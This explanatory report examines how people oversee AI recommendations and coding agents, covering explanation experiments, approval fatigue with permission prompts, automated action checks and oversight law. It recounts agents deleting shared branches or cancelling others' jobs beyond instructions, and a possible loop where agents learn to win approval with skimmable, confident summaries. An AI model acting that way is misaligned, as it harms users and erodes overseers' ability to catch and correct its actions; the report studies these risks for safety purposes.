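The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so people do best by being confident only when they are right. People who saw evidence on all three prices had the best scores and took no longer. They were more suspicious of the system, but they were also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The rates in the table correspond to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.61 for them, compared with 0.28 for those who saw the answer.

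*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no sign that people judged more accurately when they were given evidence instead of the system's estimate. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. One group clicked one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. Their average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of the five groups, while people who saw only the system's estimate had the best, 0.173. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between groups could be due to chance.

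Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened all the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, 92% of those without AI named at least one fact about the individuals, such as age or a degree, compared with 51% to 66% in the four groups with AI. Some people with AI may have mentioned the AI instead. Still, supplying evidence did not lead people to give more reasons of their own.

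In a third experiment, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between formats of AI help, but the recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people required before saying a theme was present. Without a recommendation, this threshold stayed close to that of people who had no AI. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

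Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because a test of accuracy would not reveal it. Whether it is harmful depends on the consequences of each kind of error. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower threshold also meant fewer missed themes. The same shift could be serious for a police analyst who might accuse an innocent person. The study also does not establish Benk and Miller's suggestion that expertise offers no protection, because its "experts" were lay participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle.

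### Explaining the difference from the user's likely answer

A *contrastive explanation* keeps the recommendation but explains why the AI chose that option over another. It works best when the other option is the one the user had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted the user's choice with a second model, trained on choices people made without AI help.

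The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. In one kind of explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, but that the AI suggested pilates because it would do more for her flexibility, even though resistance training might build more muscle. An ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable and mentioned no alternative.

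Participants answered five questions alone, fourteen with AI, and then five more alone. On the last five, those who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary ones and 32% for people who never had AI. While the AI was available, contrastive explanations made no detectable difference. Accuracy was 56% with contrastive explanations and 58% with ordinary ones, and both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions.

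Contrastive explanations had little chance of exposing errors in this experiment because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative shown was also wrong, and usually worse. A doctor choosing between "today" and "tomorrow" would at least see the right answer. But Miller's objection would still apply, because a contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing the recommendation over the alternative without presenting the strongest case against it.

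The learning could still matter for oversight, because a reviewer who understands the task better may catch more errors later, even when she has no time to read explanations. But the experiment measured learning only within a single session.

### The strongest case for each option

A system that gives *two-sided advice* presents the strongest case it can for each option. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes related designs in which a language model searches the biomedical literature for evidence for and against an AI suggestion, or generates arguments against a recommendation or a group's majority view. In fact-checking research that Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues cite, people followed a language model's wrong verdicts less often when they read arguments both for and against a claim.

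In the Anthropic trial, the agent argued for only one option, and the analysts lacked a reason to measure yield per hectare rather than yield per unit of cost. Giving them evidence and alternatives would supply that reason. Nobody has yet repeated the trial with an agent that argues for both options.

Equally well-written arguments for and against a recommendation can mislead users when one side is much more likely to be right. A doctor who reads a good paragraph on each side of a recommendation that is 95% likely to be right may think the odds are even. Two-sided advice suits judgment calls better than diagnoses because judgment calls have no single right answer.

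*Computational argumentation* goes further and lets the user attack individual arguments. The system arranges arguments in a network that records which ones attack which others. A common rule accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Suppose the network for the pneumonia patient starts with two arguments:

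- A: She has no fever and normal oxygen at rest, so she can go home today.
- B: She lives alone, so nobody will notice if she gets worse. (This attacks A.)

Nothing attacks B, so the rule accepts it, rejects A and recommends keeping the patient in hospital. A nurse then adds C, that the patient's niece has moved in with her. C defeats B, so A is accepted again and the recommendation changes to discharge. If Dr Abel adds D, that the patient's oxygen falls when she walks, A is rejected again, whether or not the niece is there. Each person has contributed one checkable fact, and the record shows how it affected the recommendation.

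The arguments on the screen produce the recommendation if the system calculates it from the network, but if a language model writes them after the recommendation has been made, refuting one may not change the recommendation. The rule also cannot determine whether C defeats B. For example, C might not defeat B if the niece works nights.

Miller suggests a simpler version, in which the user marks the evidence for a hypothesis and the system points out the strongest evidence against it. The system also points out any other hypothesis that the marked evidence would support. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, counts argumentation as a "pre-conclusive" form of support, meaning that people use AI while they reason but draw the conclusion themselves. Neither paper tests its proposal on users.

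### Discussing the points of disagreement

A doctor may agree with the system about the fever but disagree about the risk of living alone, and she can't express this with only accept and reject buttons. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that lets users compare their views with the AI's factor by factor and discuss the differences. Participants predicted whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. They first set a slider for each factor, such as grades, to show how much they thought it raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's sliders and could argue about any factor with a language model, which drew its facts from a separate prediction model.

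The AI could revise its estimate of a factor's effect by taking a weighted average of its old estimate and the user's. The weights were 1 − *U* for the AI's estimate and *S* for the user's, where *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is a score for the strength of the user's argument. For example, if the AI estimates that grades add 30 points to the applicant's chances and the user estimates 10, then with *U* = 0.2 and *S* = 0.8 both weights are 0.8 and the AI's new estimate is 20.

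In the experiment, 153 people who had themselves been admitted to graduate programmes judged four difficult cases, and the AI was right on half of them. Participants who deliberated with the AI were right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw an ordinary recommendation and explanation. The deliberation group followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65% in the other group, and did not follow its right predictions about as often (32% against 29%). Both groups had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so this step, known as cognitive forcing, cannot explain the difference.

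However, the deliberating group did not do significantly better than people with no AI. The AI adviser was no better than a coin toss, so much of the benefit came from ignoring it, and the study does not show how deliberation would work with a good one. The rule for changing the AI's opinion also rewards persuasive users whether or not they are right.

The sliders could also expose bad reasons. The prediction model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, because of bias in its training data. Someone who sees those numbers can object to them even if she agrees with the overall prediction.

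### Support before the decision

In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) argues that AI recommendations usually arrive at the wrong time. They come at the end of a decision process in which the person has taken no part, so a wrong one either disrupts her work or goes unnoticed. In Zhang's experiments with lay people, overreliance was worst on difficult decisions and grew with repeated use.

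Zhang worked with pilots on diversions, where a crew has to choose another airport. Zhang concludes in the thesis that AI should support the steps that lead up to the choice, in pieces small enough for pilots to use as they need them, and that a recommendation can be useful if it comes towards the end. Explanations should then show how the output fits what the pilot is trying to do at that moment, instead of how the model works. These conclusions come from qualitative studies with experts, which show what pilots find workable but don't measure how many bad diversions such a system would prevent.

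On the ward, process support could start the evening before. The system might detect that nobody has measured the patient's oxygen while she walks and that the entry about her living situation is four days old, and add both to the nurse's list. By the time Dr Bell sees a recommendation, the two most important facts would be in the record. He could still accept the recommendation without thinking, but it would be based on better information.

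### A recommendation that states what would reverse it

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (October 2026), Lumbroso proposed that every important choice people delegate to an AI system should come with its *reversal condition*, the circumstance in which the choice would have gone the other way, stated so that someone else can test it. The paper is about AI agents that write software, but the idea fits any recommendation. Lumbroso's format for recording a choice has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and the reversal condition.

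In Lumbroso's example, an AI system recommends a way of handling logins for a mobile app. The method is convenient, but a cancelled login can keep working for a short while. According to the record, the recommendation therefore reverses if the security review requires cancelled logins to stop working at the next request. A manager who knows nothing about login methods cannot judge the rationale, but can ask the security team whether the review requires this.

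For the pneumonia patient, the system might display: "Discharge today, unless her oxygen falls below 88% when she walks." The doctor then has one thing to check and knows beforehand what each result would mean. Suppose such a fall occurs in 80% of the patients whom the system wrongly recommends for discharge and in 2% of those it rightly recommends. A fall then lowers the probability that discharge is right from 95% to about 32%, as before, and no fall raises it to about 99%, whereas confirming every claim in the written rationale raised it only to 96%.

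The walk is so informative because patients usually fail it when the recommendation is wrong and rarely fail it when the recommendation is right. A doctor who applied the condition to 100 patients would correct four of the five wrong recommendations and keep about two patients in hospital needlessly, which would raise accuracy from 95% to about 97%. A badly chosen condition such as "unless her fever returns" sounds just as precise but would achieve nothing, because the temperature is already in the record.

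In practice, reversal conditions tend to describe the consequences of a mistake instead of what would reveal one. Lumbroso's team checked ten that people and AI systems had written in real projects, and all ten had this flaw. The hospital equivalent is "If this is wrong, she will be back within a week", which may be true but gives the doctor nothing to check beforehand.

A language model can also invent a condition that has no bearing on its recommendation. To test for this, Lumbroso proposes that a reader who has only the record predict whether a given change in the case would alter the recommendation. The evaluator then reruns the same model on the original and changed cases, without showing it the record, and compares the results with the prediction. A hospital could add an oxygen reading of 85% to a patient's case and see whether the system still recommends discharge. It should also change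 something irrelevant, such as her room number, to check that the recommendation stays the same.

Nobody has yet run this test, and no experiment shows that reversal conditions help reviewers catch errors. Passing the test would show that the system responds to the oxygen reading, but not that 88% is the right threshold. A condition that doctors know to be medically sound is worth checking even if the system ignores it. The hospital could take the condition from its own discharge guidelines instead of having the AI system write it.

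### The discharge case in four formats

The table shows four versions of the discharge screen for the case in which the patient is fit to leave. For each version, it gives the best justification the doctor could offer if she did everything the screen prompts her to do.

| Format | What the screen shows | What the doctor can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Discharge today." | "The system is right for 95% of patients like her." |
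| Recommendation with rationale | "Discharge today. No fever for 48 hours, oxygen normal at rest." | "I confirmed in the chart that she has no fever and that her oxygen is normal at rest." |
| Evidence for and against | "Today: no fever, oxygen normal at rest; but lives alone, no walking test. Tomorrow with a visiting nurse: safer if she gets worse; but another night in hospital." | "I preferred today to tomorrow because her niece is at home, which removes the main objection." |
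| Recommendation with reversal condition | "Discharge today, unless her oxygen falls below 88% when she walks." | "I walked her down the corridor and her oxygen stayed at 94%." |

After a bare recommendation or a rationale, any explanation the doctor can give would be equally true if the patient's oxygen fell on walking. Only the evidence format lets her explain why she chose today over tomorrow. It also includes the missing walking test, but as one item among several. The reversal condition lets her explain why the decision would be different if the patient's oxygen fell on walking, but it doesn't cover tomorrow or the niece.

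Dr Chan, who copies what she sees, can fill in a note using only what is on any of the first three screens. For the fourth, she needs a reading that is not on the screen. Dr Bell can press accept on all four, but on the fourth the log will show that he accepted a conditional recommendation without recording whether the condition held. The hospital could set the system to block him from proceeding until he enters the reading.

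Dr Dunn needs the bed, and no format removes that motive. But if the patient's oxygen falls to 85%, she can no longer write "stable, help at home" without contradicting the reversal condition next to her note. The condition limits how far she can act on her motive, but doesn't reveal it.

A reversal condition can also refer to values. The nursing home recommendation might read: "Move, unless she would rather accept a one-in-five risk of a serious fall than give up her flat." The doctor can't tell from the chart which the woman would prefer, but can ask her. The evidence format would also work here.

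No trial has compared these four screens. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on evaluative AI, in which lay people judged houses, incomes and word puzzles.

### What the alternatives cost

Users need little extra time if they only read. Benk and Miller measured a difference of about 20 seconds per decision, which would add up to ten minutes over thirty patients. Checking takes much longer. At five minutes each, thirty walks would take a doctor two and a half hours, so the hospital would have to let nurses do them beforehand or limit them to patients whose result is uncertain.

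Withholding the recommendation can also lower accuracy when the system is better than its users. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence on all three prices rejected about 21 percentage points more of the wrong answers than those who saw the recommendation, but also about 7 points more of the right ones. If those rates held for other systems, and every rejected wrong answer led to a right one, the evidence format would raise accuracy only for systems that are right less than about 76% of the time. For the discharge system, which is right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about five points. Users would probably defer more to a system they knew was this reliable, which would reduce the loss, but they would also catch fewer of its errors.

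A system that makes no recommendation can still steer users by selecting which evidence they see. In the house-price experiment, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Every participant in the evidence group whose reasoning the researchers analysed chose medium, but the correct answer was high. When a system shows weights of evidence, users can often add them up to work out what it would have recommended. A list of likely options can also steer users. If a skin lesion belongs to one of the four categories the system did not highlight, a doctor who trusts the highlighting will compare only the three highlighted diagnoses, all of which are wrong.

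This influence may be harder to notice than a recommendation, because users feel they have reached their own conclusion. A hospital could measure it the way the Anthropic trial measured the agent's influence, by randomly varying which true items of evidence the screen shows first and checking whether doctors' decisions change accordingly.

Finally, many users just want an answer. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would rather consult, only three chose Bluster. But when Kornowicz's participants could get Prudence's kind of help with one click, and money depended on their estimates, more than a third sometimes left part of it unopened. Miller expects people to avoid the extra work and intends evaluative AI for infrequent, high-stakes decisions where there is time to explore, such as the nursing home decision. A doctor with thirty discharges to decide before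 noon doesn't have that time, and a recommendation with one well-chosen condition takes less reading and directs the doctor's limited time to the patient.

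## Approving what an AI agent proposes to do

An AI agent carries out a task by running commands, editing files or buying things, and each time it asks for permission, it is recommending an action. The person who gave it the task may have to make dozens of decisions about that task, whereas a ward doctor makes one decision per discharge.

These requests are harder to judge than a discharge. They arrive in long series, often while the user is busy with something else. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a sensible request may rest on a mistake made ten steps earlier. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 82%. The user usually learns what an action is for from a description the agent wrote. Many people also use agents for work they could not do themselves.

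### One task from plan to result

Suppose Dr Abel wants the nurses to do walking oxygen tests on more patients. He can't program, so he asks a coding agent to email the nurses a daily list of patients who have not had the test.

| Stage | What the agent proposes | What Dr Abel can go by |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the patients without a walking test and email their names to the nurses each morning | His knowledge of the ward: patients who cannot walk should not be on the list |
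| Request 1 | Read the table of oxygen readings | The plan requires it, and reading alters nothing |
| Request 2 | Install a software package for handling dates | The plan may require it, but he cannot judge the package |
| Request 3 | Delete two tables of "leftover temporary data" | Only the agent's description |
| Request 4 | Send today's list | He can open the list and check the address |
| Result | A list of 14 patients | He can compare it with the patients he saw this morning |

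Dr Abel can find grounds for accepting or rejecting the plan, the email and the list, because they concern his patients, but he has none for the deletion. If one of the two tables held the neighbouring ward's only copy of its readings, the list would still be correct, so checking it would not reveal the loss.

The case is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar ones adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

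Rejecting the deletion might not protect the data either, since the agent could try to empty the tables instead. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools let users specify whether they are rejecting a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

### How users respond to permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. An earlier account from the company put the figure at 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate alone does not show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more critically, but plans may also need correcting more often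 than single commands.

A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, a model that examines proposed actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

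Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the automated check missed 17%.

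Surveys show similar habits among users of several companies' agents. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

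Being careful about an agent's output does not seem to make people careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving familiar, low-risk actions without close review can be reasonable, but 21% of respondents often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files this way.

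Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% versus 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Who makes the decisions

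Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model identified the meaningful decisions in the transcripts and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. Users therefore have much of the real authority over the goal but little over the steps, even when they approve each one.

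Expertise in the subject of the task appeared to matter more than a background in programming. Sessions with users rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, the model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

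People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

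That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Users who watch an agent may be better at noticing that it is building the wrong thing than that it is about to delete another ward's data.

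### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on work with industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and handling a failure may take more skill than normal operation. Because operators rarely have to take over from the most reliable systems, those systems may require the most training.

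Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to supervise an AI agent while it works, because reviewing its output does not reveal every harmful action. Supervision takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough knowledge of the task to recognise a mistake. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", because current agents produce more material than a person can follow, ask for repeated approvals that wear down attention, and take over the work that would have maintained people's skills.

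Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agents may then produce more of these, which makes careful review even harder. They present this loop as a possibility and offer no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

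The evidence for their argument is uneven. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but a drop within hours looks like fatigue, and a break might reverse it. Loss of skill takes longer to develop and to repair. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for it comes mostly from research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from users' own reports. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to follow agent users for months and regularly measure how well they spot errors without help. Dr Abel's problem is different, because he never had the programming skill needed to judge the deletion.

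The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation, which address fatigue, and regular practice without AI, which addresses the loss of skill. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, but warn that such monitoring could become workplace surveillance. They further propose that nobody who benefits from approval should be the overseer. Dr Abel wants his list, so he has a motive to let the agent finish. Requiring the hospital's database administrator to approve deletions would remove that motive and supply the missing skill.

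Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise partway through a longer plan. The usage data partly support both sides. Experienced users do change how they supervise, but nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions as a result.

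### Fewer approvals, better placed

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It puts more weight on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The company estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform are irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the 0.8% applied there too, a user who had to approve only irreversible actions would see about one prompt every three sessions instead of 40 per session.

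Constant prompts can also lead users to remove the protection. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts who checked every test an AI system had graded found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses.

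But asking at the right moment does not ensure a good answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, travel bookings and purchases. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or rejected each action. In another, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

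| | Every action | Actions a model referred | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model picked out every unrequested action, yet users approved 46% of them, slightly more than the 40% approved by people who had to decide on all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is weak evidence of how users would decide over a long working day. It suggests that even a well-placed prompt needs to give the user a basis for deciding. The prompts described the action and the data, recipient or amount involved. A reminder that the user had not asked for the action might have helped more.

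People who wrote their own rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Users in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some participants joined the group later without random assignment, which makes comparisons with the other groups less reliable. People may also have approved some unrequested actions simply because they thought them a good idea. For example, at least 84% of people in each group who saw the request let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight.

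Another approach is to place checks at intervals within the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, model the choice as a trade-off between the time that checks take and the time lost when an early error forces the agent to redo later steps. In a simplified version, each step takes time *s* and goes wrong with a small probability *e*, a check takes time *c*, and the user checks every *k* steps. Checks then cost *c*/*k* per step. An error wastes about half the steps between checks, which costs about *esk*/2 per step. The total is lowest at

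*k* = √(2*c*/(*es*)).

If a check takes 30 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 17 steps. If 8% go wrong, the user should check about every nine. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time when checks were spread through them.

The simplified calculation assumes that the user recognises every error at the next check and that the agent can redo the work. Neither assumption holds for Dr Abel's deletion, because he would not recognise the mistake and the data would be gone by the next check. Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, regardless of when the regular checks are scheduled.

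### What each design lets the user say

The table shows how Dr Abel could justify his decisions under several designs, assuming that he uses each one properly.

| Design | What he could say | Tests with users |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | "These are the right patients, and the nurses read their email at seven." | Usage data show frequent rejections, but not whether users reject the bad plans |
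| Approving only irreversible steps | "I knew the deletion was permanent, so I asked the database administrator first." | Yan tested a similar design, in which a model chose the prompts, and it blocked no more unrequested actions |
| Previewing the effects | "The neighbouring ward used one of these tables this morning, so I refused." | Proposed, with only indirect evidence |
| Undo | "I could not judge the deletion, but we can restore the tables for 30 days." | Users ask for it, but its effect on their decisions is untested |
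| A summary from another source | "The database's own log shows who uses the tables." | Tested with an automated judge, but not with people |

Plan approval suits people like Dr Abel, who know what they want but not how to program it. Its weakness is that the agent may later depart from the plan, which even experienced developers may overlook. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite this research as showing that developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found developers taking passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. The deletion was not in Dr Abel's plan, so a system that compared each action with the approved plan could at least have alerted him to it.

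A preview of effects would give him something to check. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without close review. This may be because careful people are more inclined to look at such displays, and the researchers leave testing whether previews improve decisions to future studies. A preview could also include a reversal condition, such as "delete, unless anyone has used these tables this month".

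If Dr Abel can undo the agent's actions, he needs less justification for approving them because a mistake does less harm. But someone has to notice the mistake in time, and his list would look correct, giving him no reason to check for one. Staff on the neighbouring ward might discover the loss only when they next needed the readings. Undo also can't recall an email with patients' names that has gone to the wrong address.

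To add anything, a preview or summary should not depend on the agent's own account. When Anthropic built its automated check, it withheld the agent's messages and the results of its actions, leaving only the user's instructions and the proposed actions. Including the withheld material made the check worse at catching actions that went too far, possibly because the agent's framing influenced the judgment. Nobody has shown that people judge better under the same restriction, and a bare database command would mean nothing to Dr Abel. He needs a translation based on the command and the database's records. He could then check the agent's description, "leftover temporary data", before pressing accept.

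## What the law asks of the person who signs off

A law on human oversight can require that a person take part in a decision, that she be able to override the system, or that she have grounds for her choice and record them. The laws below deal mainly with taking part and overriding. Several also regulate what information the reviewer must consider, but none expressly requires her to record why she accepted a particular recommendation.

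### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

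The European Commission raised the worry behind this rule in 1992, when it proposed a forerunner of Article 22. It warned that a computer's results look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight.

Organisations may be tempted to add a person who only presses a button so that their decisions don't count as "solely" automated. *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), from the EU's data protection regulators, still treats a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also call for a record of how far people are involved and at what stage, but not of the reviewer's reasons in each case.

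Dr Bell has the authority and the competence but considers no data. A regulator could well conclude that the system discharged his patients.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

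The judgment does not set a percentage for "strongly". It concerns a score that one company sends to another. Its reasoning may also apply to a recommendation that a hospital produces and reviews itself, but the Court has not decided that.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation resembles a reversal condition. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the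 customer's.

A fluent rationale that a language model writes after the fact would not meet the "actually applied" standard. But the right to this explanation applies to automated decisions, so a patient whose doctor was meaningfully involved may have a weaker claim to learn how the system assessed her than a patient whose doctor accepted everything it recommended.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills that gap by imposing duties on the makers and users of *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits.

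Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

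Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation could meet these duties without ever asking a reviewer for her reasons in a particular case. The article does not mention time, though "support" could include it. A hospital that trains Dr Bell well but gives him 90 seconds per patient could at least argue that it complies.

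Article 86 comes closest to a duty to have reasons. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. If such a decision significantly affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies even if a human genuinely reviewed the output and made the final decision. An organisation can hardly answer such a request honestly if nobody knows why the reviewer agreed with the system.

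Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to hiring, credit and similar uses from 2 August 2026. Under amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, still applies from August 2026, but only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The classification rules were also postponed, so people may be unable to use Article 86 before December 2027. A discharge system regulated as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date and outside Article 86.

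### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it allows ministers to make regulations on the subject.

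The change generally lets organisations make significant decisions without human involvement, as long as they inform those affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data, so a British hospital could not simply remove Dr Bell and let the discharge system decide.

### Colorado's presumption

A regulator who suspects that a reviewer treated the review as a formality usually has to prove it, but Colorado has reversed that burden of proof. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about employment, loans, housing, health care and several other matters. To meet that standard, a tool's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and affect the outcome.

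On 19 November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules, which *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes and applies to hiring. If a tool produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the score "was seen by the decision maker during the decision".

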